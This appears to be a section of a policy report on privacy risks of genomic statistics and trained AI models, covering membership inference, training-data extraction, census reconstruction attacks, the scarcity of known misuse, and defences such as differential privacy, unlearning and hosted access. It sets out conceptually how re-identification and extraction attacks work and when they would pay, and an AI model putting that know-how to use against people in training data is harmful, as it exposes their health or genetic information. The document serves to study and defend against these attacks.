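As of December 2026, no one outside research is publicly known to have used membership inference or training-data extraction to expose a person, whether from genomic statistics or an AI model. Green reported the same about genomic summary results in 2018. People have, however, used extraction for gain in lawsuits against AI developers. How reassuring the lack of known cases is depends on how many chances attackers have had and whether anyone would have noticed an attack.

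### A ladder of evidence

Calling an attack "demonstrated" hides a large difference between a test on data that researchers prepared and a test on a file anyone can download. "Exploited" likewise covers both failed attempts and real injuries. The ladder below separates these, from the weakest evidence of danger to the strongest:

| Evidence | Genomic statistics | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Proof on paper | Visscher and Hill's formula | Nothing as exact for large models |
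| Laboratory demonstration | Homer's DNA mixtures, Braun's breast cancer data, the mock study by Bu and colleagues | LiRA on models that researchers trained, planted sequences in Evo |
| Demonstration on a live release | None among these studies | Text from GPT-2, most of a novel from Llama 3.1 70B, a little DNA from Evo 2 |
| Attempted misuse | None known | None known against people in the data |
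| Documented harm to a person | None known | None known |

Extraction from models is therefore one rung above the attack that led NIH to close its tables. Homer, Braun and Bu all worked with statistics they had measured or calculated themselves, from DNA or genotypes they already had. But the ladder ranks attacks by how well established they are, which is a poor guide to how much harm they would do. Most of what researchers have extracted from released models was already public.

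The study that named five of ten participants in a genome project did target a live release, but it doesn't belong in the table because it started from individual genomes. *Using game theory to thwart multistage privacy intrusions when sharing data* (Wan, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2021) reports that NIH responded by moving some of the participants' demographic details into controlled access. This response was much narrower than the one in 2008, although the evidence was stronger.

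### Reviews of real attacks

Most reviews count re-identification attacks, in which someone identifies the people in records after the data holder has removed their names. These attacks differ from inference attacks, but the reviews are the best evidence of who attacks published data and why.

*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 successful attacks, six of them on health data. Researchers carried out 11 of the 14 to demonstrate or measure a risk. Two provided evidence for court cases. In the remaining attack, journalists identified a woman from internet searches that AOL had published.

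On average, the attackers identified 26% of the records, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 48%. The review included only studies that had identified someone, so this average isn't the chance that an attack will work. Many of the databases were also small, and 12 of the 14 had not been stripped of identifying details to any recognised standard. Only one of the attacks on health data was on a dataset that met the US standard, and it correctly identified 2 of 15,000 people.

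Later reviews found more attacks. *Re-Identification Attacks* (Henriksen-Bulmer and Jeary) counted 55 successful ones, 40 of them published since 2009. *De-Identification Guideline* (Krehling, 2020) examined 60 re-identified datasets and judged that better use of known methods might have prevented most of the failures. *De-anonymization of health data* (Aguelal and Palmieri, 2025) screened 1,170 papers and found 17 that reported measured attacks on health data, including genomic data. The 42 studies that Thomas and colleagues found concern only genetic data. These totals overlap, so adding them would count some attacks twice.

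We can't tell from any of this whether criminals leave such data alone, because Henriksen-Bulmer and Jeary, like Aguelal and Palmieri, looked for attacks in peer-reviewed papers, and criminals don't publish their attacks there. The growth in the totals mostly reflects growing academic interest. Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, searched the literature up to November 2024 and found so few described attempts on patient data that they had to include other kinds of data.

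In *Global healthcare fairness*, Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022) searched more than 10,000 US news publications over five years for words such as "re-identification" and "deanonymize", and found 186 relevant stories. Of these, 143 discussed the problem in theory, 20 covered new research and 23 concerned actual cases, none of which involved health data. They argue that, given the interest in the subject, journalists would have covered more cases if more had been publicly known.

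That is reasonable, but it applies only to cases that were already public. A reporter writing about a woman who lost her job wouldn't use the word "re-identification" unless the woman knew how her employer had learned of her illness. El Emam and colleagues repeat an anecdote about a banker who matched loan applications to a cancer registry to find patients with outstanding loans. Nobody seems to have confirmed it, and the paper points out that anyone who knew the details of such an attack would be unlikely to publish them.

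The reassuring studies are also less independent than they look. Bradley Malin of Vanderbilt University co-wrote the 2011 review, the game-theoretic papers discussed below, and Slobogin, Tellis and colleagues (2025), *A decade of research on genetic privacy*, which concludes that re-identification is a real threat but that people often overstate the risk. A later notice, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015), *Correction*, disclosed that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics. The review's four authors all did consulting work on de-identification. Their counts may well be right, but independent counts would be useful too.

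### Extraction as evidence in court

Some people openly use extraction outside research. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled largely in GEMA's favour. The court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by coincidence, so the models must have memorised them. It held that both the memorised copies in the models and the lyrics shown to users infringed copyright. OpenAI could still appeal.

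The New York Times had offered similar evidence when it sued OpenAI in 2023, including examples of GPT-4 repeating its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had paid someone to hack its products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get those results.

These litigants used extraction outside research and for their own gain, so their use counts as exploitation under the definition given earlier. But it is poor evidence of danger to people in the training data, because the songwriters' own representative extracted the songs, which were already public, and the developer bore the loss. Similarly, in a dispute between a newspaper and a public health department over a cancer registry, an expert witness re-identified 18 of 20 patients to help the court decide.

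Extraction can also help the people whose data a developer used. A patient who suspects that a company trained a model on their clinic's notes could use extraction to prove it. With open weights, the patient or their expert could do this without the developer's cooperation, so restricting the weights would make some abuses harder to expose.

Copyright holders have to publicise a successful extraction to benefit from it in a lawsuit, so we hear about those uses and not about snoopers, who do better by keeping quiet.

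### How much does silence prove?

Suppose that attackers misuse a share *r* of all releases, and that someone notices a fraction *d* of the misuse. Each release then has a probability *rd* of producing a known case. The probability of seeing no cases at all in *n* releases is

(1 − *rd*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*nrd*</sup>

This falls to 5% when *nrd* is about 3. If misuse were any more common than that, a completely clean record would be a surprise. The 95% upper bound on the rate of misuse is therefore

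*r* ≈ 3/(*nd*)

If there have been 1,000 releases with no known misuse, and someone would notice every case, the 95% upper bound on the share of releases misused is about 0.3%. If people notice only one case in 20, the bound rises to about 6%, or 60 releases. With 60 misused releases, we would expect to hear about three, but there would still be about a 5% chance of hearing about none.

| Releases worth attacking | All misuse noticed | 20% noticed | 5% noticed |
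|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 100 | 3% | 15% | 60% |
| 50 | 6% | 30% | No useful limit |

The choice of rows matters as much as the choice of columns, because *n* should include only releases that gave an attacker a real opportunity. If 950 of the 1,000 are tables from huge studies, or models trained on public web pages, they are weak evidence about the other 50. A hundred fine-tuned versions of one model aren't a hundred separate opportunities if they share the same private records. A model released last month doesn't count for much yet either.

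Nobody has measured *d*, but it must differ greatly between kinds of misuse. An insurer that screened thousands of applicants would need staff, contracts and computer records, and an employee might talk. If *d* were 50%, finding no cases in 1,000 suitable releases would give a bound of 0.6%. For a man checking whether his ex-wife had joined a psychiatric study, *d* might be 1%, which would raise the bound to 30%. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence against organised, large-scale exploitation but almost no evidence against private snooping.

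This also makes it misleading to compare inference attacks with ordinary data breaches. Behre and colleagues cite 725 breaches of US health data in 2023, involving more than 133 million records. US law requires organisations to report any health-data breach that affects 500 or more patients, and hacking a server often leaves traces. Inference attacks have no equivalent source of reports, because someone who has downloaded a table or a model can attack it without touching the publisher's computers. Breaches are probably far more common, but the published counts make the difference look larger than it is.

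Prosecutions are an even weaker guide. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Investigators apply game theory to study of genomic privacy* (2017), nobody had yet been prosecuted for attacking the privacy of de-identified genomic data. A prosecution requires someone to discover the attack, trace it to a person and show that it broke a law.

A developer that hosts a model can look for suspicious patterns in users' queries, such as thousands of attempts to complete the same patient's record. A year without such patterns is useful evidence that few people, if any, tried the attack through the service. The developer can't collect the same evidence once the weights are public, so a year without known attacks should reassure it less after an open release.

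### Why an attacker might not bother

The best reason to believe misuse is rare is that most attackers have easier options. Criminals value medical records because the personal details can help them secure loans, open bank accounts and obtain prescription drugs. De-identified research data usually lacks the names, addresses and social security numbers that such fraud requires. Hacking accounted for 72% of breaches in the two years of US breach reports that Seastedt and colleagues analysed. A thief who can take complete records from a hospital server has little reason to run a statistical test to learn that a patient was probably in a study.

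People sometimes announce that they took part in genetics research. Slobogin and colleagues describe a study of 4,020 tweets, more than 100 of which revealed that someone had joined a genetics research programme. Participants made about 80% of these disclosures themselves, and programme organisers made the rest, usually as publicity.

*The law of genetic privacy*, a 2019 legal review, finds "no tsunami of efforts" to re-identify people from their DNA. It considers this unsurprising in research, where institutions risk penalties and bad publicity if they fail to protect data. An anonymous person who downloads an open file has no such reputation to protect. *Genomic variant sharing*, a position statement from the same year, found no evidence of harm from sharing individual variants for clinical use. It says early fears about genetic discrimination by insurers had not come true in the UK, partly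 because of legislation and an insurance code. If so, the UK's experience may not hold in countries with weaker rules.

Wan, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2015), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Re-Identification Risk*, turned the argument from incentives into a model. The publisher first decides how much detail to release about a person, for example an exact age or only a range. The attacker then sees the data and decides whether to attack. If success is worth *L*, the probability of success is π and the attempt costs *c*, the attacker expects to gain

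*L*π − *c*

and attacks only if this is above zero. Wan and colleagues set *c* at $4 a record, roughly what an online data broker charged. If a name were worth $100 to the attacker, the attack would pay only when its chance of success was above 4%. A publisher can therefore blur the data just enough to make the attack unprofitable. In their case study, which used census data, this allowed the publisher to share more than the usual US standard for health data does.

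In 2017 the same group applied game theory to genomic data. Wan, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2017), in *Expanding Access to Large-Scale Genomic Data While Promoting Privacy*, complained that earlier demonstrations had focused on worst-case scenarios. Their 2021 paper tested the approach on a two-stage attack. The attacker first compares markers on a man's Y chromosome with a genealogy database to guess his surname, then looks for someone with that surname, birth year and home state in public records. Wan and colleagues simulated a population of 600,000 and let 1,000 people decide what to publish:

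| What people publish | Data shared | People re-identified |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 76% |
| Birth year and state only | 30% | 19% |
| Everything or nothing, whichever the model recommends | 30% | 6% |
| The details that the model recommends | 86% | 0.5% |
| As above, but never enough to make an attack pay | 85% | 0% |

Hiding about a seventh of the data removed nearly all the risk, which supports looking for a small change to a release before withholding it. But the experiment concerned individual genomes, and nobody can yet mask one patient's contribution to a trained model's weights as easily as they can delete a genetic marker from a file.

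The zero in the last row also depends on assumptions about the attacker's motives. No one in that simulation attacks at a loss, and the attacker gains exactly what the victim loses. The 2015 case study set the attacker's gain equal to the fine for a privacy violation, which no real attacker collects. A stalker, or a relative in a custody dispute, might spend $1,000 on information that no broker would buy. Malin told Vanderbilt University Medical Center that the question is "whether you've represented the rules of the game correctly". The models probably do that for commercial data thieves, but they leave out the main reason someone with a personal grudge would attack.

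Assuming a fixed cost per record is also a poor fit for some attacks on models. A LiRA attacker may have to train hundreds of reference models, but can then use them to test many people at little extra cost. If the preparation costs $20,000 and a correct answer is worth $100, the attack loses money on 50 patients but could make a large profit on 5,000. The attack is therefore unattractive to a lone snooper and more attractive to a company with a long list of names. The company would be easier to catch but could do far more damage.

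### Falling costs

The argument from incentives weakens as attacks get easier. The 2008 method requires genotype data, which has become far more common. Wan and colleagues reported that by 2021, consumer testing companies held data on more than 10% of the US population. Most of it isn't public, though some customers post their own.

Data brokers sell much of the other information an attacker might need. Slobogin and colleagues describe research showing how someone could buy a series of datasets to link two files that share too little information to match directly. The researchers built a program to find the most promising series within a fixed budget, and demonstrated the attack with voter records from two US states.

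Breaches could also help attackers by supplying the similar patient records that LiRA requires. But if the stolen records already include the target's diagnosis, the attacker doesn't need to infer it. Breaches therefore increase the risk most when the stolen file lacks the sensitive fact, such as participation in a study of addiction.

The skill required used to be another barrier. When Aguelal and Palmieri looked for the code behind the 17 attacks they examined, only five papers linked to it, and one link was dead. Two more teams supplied theirs on request. Anyone repeating the other attacks had to rebuild them from the written description. AI agents can now do much of that programming, search public records and compare the results. They can't supply a missing genotype or strengthen a weak statistical signal, so they help most with attacks that already work but take a lot of work to carry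 out.

A clean record is therefore weaker evidence about future misuse than the 3/(*nd*) formula suggests, since the formula assumes that the rate of misuse stays the same. Suppose an attack on a clinic's model would have cost $5,000 in 2022 for information worth $1,000, and costs $200 today. Four years without recorded misuse would mostly show that the attack used to cost more than the information was worth.

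## Which defences are ready, and what do they cost?

Differential privacy comes closest to a defence that will hold up as attacks get easier, because it limits what an attacker can learn by any method, including methods nobody has invented yet. That is especially valuable for open weights, which a developer can't recall. The US Census Bureau has used differential privacy for a national census, but it still makes AI models much less accurate. The other defences mostly reduce accuracy less, but they leave more people exposed.

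### What differential privacy guarantees

A publisher who uses differential privacy adds randomness to a release, so that any result would have been almost as likely without any one person's record. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that *D* contains one extra record. A method *M* of producing releases is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*] + δ

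and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. The δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the guarantee fails, usually no more than one divided by the number of records.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let *S* be all the results that would lead an attacker to flag the person as a member. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate and the one on the right is its false-positive rate, so

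true-positive rate ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × false-positive rate + δ

Ignoring δ, an attacker who tolerates a false-positive rate of 0.1% faces these limits:

| ε | e<sup>ε</sup> | Highest possible true-positive rate | Most that a positive result can raise a 50% suspicion to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 88% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit | 99.97% |

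At ε = 8 the formula gives a limit of 298%, which rules nothing out because it is above 100%. Real attacks usually fall well short of the limit, so training at ε = 8 may still protect people, but the developer can show this only by attacking the model.

Differential privacy protects individuals but does not hide facts about a whole group. Someone could still use accurate, differentially private frequencies to claim that an ethnic group is prone to some trait, as Tiffin feared.

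### The Census Bureau attacks its own tables

After the 2010 census, the Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single census blocks, which can have just one resident. It protected residents' privacy mainly by swapping some households' records between places. It was much stricter about individual records, releasing only a 10% sample and identifying no area with fewer than 100,000 people. Like the geneticists of 2008, it assumed that combining people's data in tables hid the individuals.

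*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption by working backwards from the tables to the records. Suppose a block has three residents. One table lists a man and a woman in their early thirties and a woman in her early seventies. Another lists two white residents and one Asian resident, and a third, which covers only white residents, lists the man and the older woman. The younger woman must be the Asian resident, so anyone who knows that a particular 32-year-old woman lives there can learn her race.

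The researchers did this for the whole country, using 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct each person's block, sex, age range, race and ethnicity. They reconstructed every record correctly in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker could identify these blocks from the published tables alone. The records still contained the Bureau's swaps, so the researchers also compared them with people's actual answers. In these blocks, 3.4 million people differed in race or ethnicity from the most common combination on their block. An attacker could infer their answers with 95% accuracy.

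Critics disputed that this put anyone at real risk. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) challenged an earlier claim by Bureau researchers that an attacker could re-identify 179 million people. He argued that a practically infinite number of different reconstructions fit the tables, each of which would attach different identities to the records. This objection is much weaker against the figure of 97 million, which counts only people in blocks where an attacker can verify the reconstruction. It still has force for the other two-thirds of the population.

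Other critics argued that the attack did no better than guessing. On a block where almost everyone is white, guessing that a resident is white will usually be right, so a high overall success rate proves little. But guessing the most common answer on the block would be wrong for all of the 3.4 million, so the attack revealed something new about them. Their neighbours may well have known it already, and race is usually less sensitive than a diagnosis. Still, the Bureau had less freedom than NIH to accept a small risk, because federal law requires it to keep people's answers confidential whether or not disclosure would hurt them.

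The method may also have had some use outside academic research. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines writes that demographers have admitted that reconstructing census records was common practice. He also calls it an open secret that political operatives did so to help draw electoral districts in their party's favour. An open secret is weak evidence, and using reconstructed records to draw districts is different from exposing an individual resident.

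### Adding noise instead of closing access

NIH responded to the attack on its data by requiring people to apply for access to the tables. The Census Bureau kept its 2020 tables open to everyone but added differentially private noise, which made the published counts slightly too high or too low.

Abowd and colleagues compared adding noise with withholding more figures and swapping more records. They found that only the noise stopped the reconstruction attacks while keeping the figures accurate enough for redrawing electoral districts. Most of them had worked at the Bureau and so had an interest in the result, but Desfontaines, a privacy specialist, gives the same account of why the Bureau chose noise. According to Desfontaines, the Bureau set the privacy parameters to keep the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection, without aiming for a strong formal guarantee. The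 best evidence for the 2020 defence is therefore that known attacks failed against it.

Noise distorts figures for small places the most. In the simplest version, the publisher adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε to a count, which is about 1.4 people at ε = 1. Each further statistic about the same people uses up more ε, so a publisher who divides ε = 1 equally among 100 counts has 0.01 for each, and the standard deviation rises to 141. That is 0.14% of a county of 100,000 people, but nearly three times the population of a block of 50. Better methods need much less noise, but figures for small places are still affected most.

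The 2020 census figures were less accurate than those from 2010, and demographers and social scientists had to change how they worked with them. Desfontaines notes that the errors were also much easier to see. Swapping had put errors into the 2010 tables too, but users had been able to ignore them. The anger at the 2020 census was therefore partly about new errors and partly about learning that the data had never been exact.

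### The ban of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding random noise to any statistical product. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), normally requires the agencies to use coarsening, such as rounding or wider age ranges, and lets them withhold figures only as a last resort. The order took effect immediately, without public comment, according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026).

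According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban covers record swapping and synthetic data as well as differential privacy, so the Bureau can't return to its 2010 method either.

The Bureau's leaders defended the order at a statistics conference in August. They argued that users can see coarsening and withheld figures more easily than noise, and so can allow for them (Hart 2026, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*). The argument holds for swapping, because agencies usually keep its details secret. It is much less convincing for differential privacy, because an agency can publish exactly how much noise it added. Researchers can then include that noise in a margin of error, whereas they can do little with a withheld figure.

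Hart also points out that Bureau staff had long presented the choice of ε as a technical matter, when it was a policy decision about how much risk to accept. This criticism is fair and applies equally to AI developers. It is a reason to choose ε openly, but not to ban noise.

The order bans noise but leaves the Bureau's legal duty of confidentiality in place, so the Bureau will have to publish less detail about small groups. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), from an association of data users, gives the example of Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 people. It adds that even critics of the 2020 noise are worried. Local officials who need the missing figures would have to get special permission, swear to keep the data confidential and work in a secure research facility. The ban may therefore bring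 back restricted access that noise had helped the Bureau avoid.

Johnson and Bowen argue in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves privacy protection back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the Census Bureau itself has called insufficient. Hart lists several questions the Bureau hasn't answered, including how it will measure disclosure risk without differential privacy's formal accounting.

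The order doesn't affect figures that the Bureau has already published. The Bureau plans to release a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027. It also plans to make the American Community Survey, a yearly survey that many local governments rely on, comply fully with the order by 2029. In August it postponed the survey's one-year results indefinitely. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, blamed the order for the delay. The Census Bureau (2026) later rescheduled those results for 29 October, and on 4 December it was aiming to publish the five-year results in January 2027.

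The department banned noise because of complaints about accuracy, not because an attacker had defeated it. A developer who trains a model privately could face the same complaints.

### Training a model privately

In ordinary training, the developer repeatedly takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, meaning the change to the weights that would help the model predict that example. The developer then adjusts the weights using the average of these gradients. Private training adds two steps. The developer first clips each gradient, shrinking it if it is longer than a fixed limit, so that no example can have an outsized influence. The developer then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients to hide whether any one example was in the training data.

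Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, used this method to train a Google language model with 1 billion parameters at ε = 2. The noise they added to each weight's gradient had a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the clipping limit. Across a billion weights, the noise had a total length of about 19,000 times the limit. The gradients from a batch of 500 examples can add up to at most 500 times the limit, so the noise would have been far larger than the gradients. They therefore used batches of about 518,000 sequences of text, on 2,048 of Google's AI chips.

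They released the weights and compared VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier school science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing the sensible ending to a passage | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General-knowledge trivia | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The comparison between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may slightly overstate how much private training reduces usefulness, because they trained VaultGemma with the older data and methods of Gemma 2.

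In return, VaultGemma appears to have memorised very little. The researchers prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no matches, even allowing for small differences. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some text. Finding no matches in a million samples suggests an average memorisation rate below about three in a million, by the same reasoning as the 3/(*nd*) formula.

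The guarantee of ε = 2 covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. If a patient's notes fill four sequences, the combined ε can be as high as 8, which is too weak to be a useful limit. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. To protect patients, a hospital would have to define the unit as everything a patient contributed, which requires more noise or more patients.

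VaultGemma was the largest open-weight language model that anyone had trained privately from the start. Research published since then has often used smaller models. *DP-OPD* (2026), which describes a way to compress a language model privately, reports results for an 82-million-parameter model at ε = 2. Llama 3.1 70B, the model that memorised most of a Harry Potter novel, is about 70 times the size of VaultGemma.

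### Private fine-tuning and false statements

Many developers would prefer to privately fine-tune an existing model on sensitive data, which is much cheaper. Sinha and colleagues warn that this protects only the fine-tuning data, not anything the model memorised earlier, so calling the result "private" can create a false sense of security. This may be an acceptable compromise for a model trained on public web pages and then fine-tuned on a clinic's notes, because the notes are the main concern.

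The cost can still be high. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They asked it to write articles on some of the same topics, split the results into separate claims and checked each claim against the real article. The average share of claims that were correct was:

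| Training | Articles about AI | Articles about science |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private fine-tuning lost most of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning, and at ε = 8 the model did no better on AI topics than without fine-tuning. Despite this loss, neither setting guarantees a useful limit on membership inference at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

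The automatic checker was imperfect, but human judges who reviewed a sample of the AI-written articles saw the same pattern. Among the better articles, they found support in the source for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's (ε = 16). The usual measure of how well a model predicts text often didn't reveal the problem, and the private model sometimes scored better on it even when it made more false statements.

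Ramesh and colleagues also found that a privately trained model learns a fact only if it appears several times in the data. This follows from the definition, which limits how much any one record can affect the result. In medicine, private training will therefore tend to discard what is unusual about patients with rare diseases. An ordinary model often exposes these patients the most, so the defence protects them by making the model less useful for people like them.

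### Private models of DNA

Genetic studies are hard to protect with differential privacy because they rarely include enough people to offset the noise it adds. Belfiore and colleagues trained models on 2,504 genomes, with and without differential privacy. At ε = 1, membership attacks generally became less successful, though results varied considerably from run to run. The smaller private model imitated the mix of variant types best, but no model, private or not, reproduced the statistics of the real data. The models often placed variants outside the real range of positions on the chromosome, and a geneticist would learn more from a table of allele frequencies than from their output.

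In *On Utility and Privacy in Synthetic Genomic Data*, Oprisanu, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2021) tested six ways of generating synthetic genomes, using 1,000 SNPs from groups of 117 to 2,504 people. No method combined high usefulness with strong privacy in every test. Some researchers have hoped that synthetic genomes would protect people even without differential privacy, because none belongs to a real person. But the method that best preserved the statistics of small groups also left participants more exposed. Another method became more useful and more private as the group grew, but the team still couldn't predict who would be vulnerable without settling on a specific dataset and testing everyone in it.

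### Removing duplicates and sensitive records

Developers can cheaply remove repeated text before training. There is good evidence that this helps, because repetition makes text much easier to extract. But it may not be enough for a large model, since Evo could reproduce even DNA sequences planted only once. Removing duplicates also doesn't protect a patient whose record was already unique, and a search for identical text misses differently worded notes about the same patient.

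Developers sometimes repeat text on purpose. Google, for example, sampled some sources more often than others because their quality differed. A strict rule against repetition could therefore make a model slightly worse.

Leaving out sensitive records is more reliable. An attack can't correctly identify someone as a member of a dataset that doesn't include them, although it may still flag them if a relative took part. However, the patients most at risk often belong to underrepresented groups, and leaving them out would make a medical model less accurate for others in those groups. Once they are removed, other patients also become the most unusual in the dataset.

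Removing only the sensitive part of a record works much less well. Oprisanu and colleagues note that hiding sensitive portions of a genome is ineffective because an attacker can infer them from the rest, as researchers did with James Watson's genome. Filters for personal information are also only a partial solution for language models, because they can protect only what they recognise. Google filtered certain personal information out of the training data for its Gemma models, and the ordinary models still memorised some text, though the test counted any kind of text and so doesn't show that the filter missed personal details.

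### Unlearning

Unlearning means trying to remove a record's influence from a trained model, either because the developer has found that the record shouldn't have been in the training data or because a patient has withdrawn consent. The surest way is to retrain the model without the record, which is practical for a small medical classifier but extremely expensive for a large language model.

Methods that need less compute adjust the existing weights so that the model treats the record as if it had never seen it. One way is to train the model to predict the record badly, but this can go too far, because a record predicted unusually badly may stand out as much as one predicted unusually well. To test the result against a strong attack such as LiRA, a developer needs reference models trained without the record, and training them takes much of the compute that unlearning was meant to save.

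Unlearning also doesn't protect against people who already have the original weights. It can even help them, because they can compare the two versions, and the records whose predictions changed most are likely to be the ones someone wanted to remove. For open weights, unlearning is therefore useful mainly before release.

### Testing with planted records

A developer can measure leakage by adding some invented records to the training data, leaving similar ones out, and testing how well an attack can distinguish the two after training. This test shows whether the other defences have worked, but it doesn't protect anyone by itself.

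Planted records can also test a claim of differential privacy. Rearranging the earlier formula and ignoring δ, a model's true ε must be at least

ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

In the original LiRA set-up that Jebreel and Sánchez repeated, the attack identified 10.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The ratio of these rates is 103, and its natural logarithm is about 4.6, so no one could truthfully claim a smaller ε for models trained that way. If a developer claims ε = 2, the attack's underlying true-positive rate should not exceed 0.74% at the same false-positive rate. If a test shows 5% and chance can't explain it, the code probably contains a mistake.

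A reassuring result is harder to interpret, because it covers only the attacks the developer tried. An attack that flags 0.1% of non-members will flag only about one in a set of 1,000 held-back records, so measuring that rate with any precision requires tens of thousands of them. The developer can hold back as many records as it needs, but a clinic with 5,000 real notes can't plant many without changing the model it wants to test. Planted records must also resemble real ones. Random strings are easy to create, but a model may memorise them more readily than a typical patient's notes and less readily than those of a patient with a very rare disease.

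### Keeping the weights and offering access

Hosted access is the alternative to weakening the model or its data. It is similar to federated analysis, which geneticists have developed for patient records. Researchers send their code to the institution that holds the data and receive only the results. Casaletto, Bernier and colleagues explain in *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* (2023) that this lets scientists use records that could not legally leave a hospital.

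They also warn that outsiders can attack the results, or any model built from the data, with methods such as membership inference. A participant in the network could also tamper with the training to make later inferences easier. Hosting an AI model has the same weakness, as the attacks on Google's and Amazon's services showed.

A host can add noise to its answers, but the privacy loss (ε) accumulates with use. By the simplest accounting, 1,000 answers at ε = 0.01 each add up to ε = 10, so a host that enforces a fixed limit on the total would eventually have to stop answering. Limits for each user don't solve this if an attacker can open many accounts. But a host can respond to a new attack by returning less detail or replacing the model, which no developer can do with released weights.

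Withholding a model's weights hurts users who need them, such as a hospital that can't send its patients' records to an outside company. A secure research facility would let some of these users study the model, but they would have to apply for access and travel there, the same kind of requirements that worry rural census users.

### How mature each defence is

In the ratings below, "high" means that people have tested the defence against strong attacks and at the scale in use, and that its cost is known. "Medium" means that one of these three conditions is not met or that the defence leaves a known gap, and "low" means that more than one condition is not met.

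| Defence | Maturity | What it costs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private noise in published tables | High | Accuracy for small places and groups | Users may reject it, as with the US census |
| Private training from the start, at ε of about 2 | Medium | About five years of progress in capability | Largest open example has 1 billion parameters |
| Private fine-tuning, at ε of 8 or more | Low | Most of the factual gain from fine-tuning, in one study | No useful formal limit |
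| Synthetic genomes without differential privacy | Low | Some loss of accuracy | Exposes some participants unpredictably |
| Removing duplicates | Medium | Very little | Unique records |
| Leaving out whole records | Medium | A worse model for the groups left out | Relatives, and newly unusual records |
| Unlearning | Low | From little to a full retraining | Copies that people already have |
| Testing with planted records | Medium | Preparation before training, and computing time | Finds leaks but doesn't stop them |
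| Hosted access | Medium | Users can't freely study or adapt the model | Attacks through the answers |

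## What do data custodians and regulators require before weights are released?

No defence for trained models is both well tested and free of major drawbacks, but organisations that hold sensitive data or enforce privacy law have had to decide what researchers may do with weights. In March 2025, NIH stopped researchers from freely sharing generative AI models trained on its controlled-access genomic data. Much like its 2008 decision, this was a response to research on attacks and had no end date. In the European Union, developers instead have to show how much an attacker could learn from the particular model.

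### NIH's pause on sharing models

Researchers who get controlled-access data from NIH agree not to share it, or any "data derivatives", with anyone not named in their access request. NIH announced in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) that it considers generative models trained on such data, and their parameters, to be data derivatives.

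Researchers may continue to train these models if NIH has approved that use of the data. Until NIH issues guidance, they may share a model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they must give it up when the project closes. A team that wants to keep using its model can ask to renew the project. NIH also reminded researchers that entering controlled data into a public AI tool breaks their agreement.

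These terms are stricter than the ones NIH set for summary statistics in 2008, when scientists could apply for withdrawn tables. The 2025 notice bans passing data on without written approval, but it gives no procedure for requesting another team's model. Even a scientist approved to use the same genomes can't have the model without becoming a collaborator. This restriction does little to protect participants' privacy, because the scientist already has their genomes.

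Making teams delete their models is also hard to reverse. NIH kept the tables it closed in 2008 and could reopen them ten years later, but a team that has deleted a model must train it again. Until it does, nobody can check the results the team obtained with the model, and privacy researchers can't test whether it leaked information about its training data.

NIH limited the notice to generative models, which makes some sense because these models can reproduce training records. But membership inference also works on models that only classify, including some that diagnose patients from scans. The notice doesn't make clear whether the weights of a model that predicts disease from a genome would count as a derivative.

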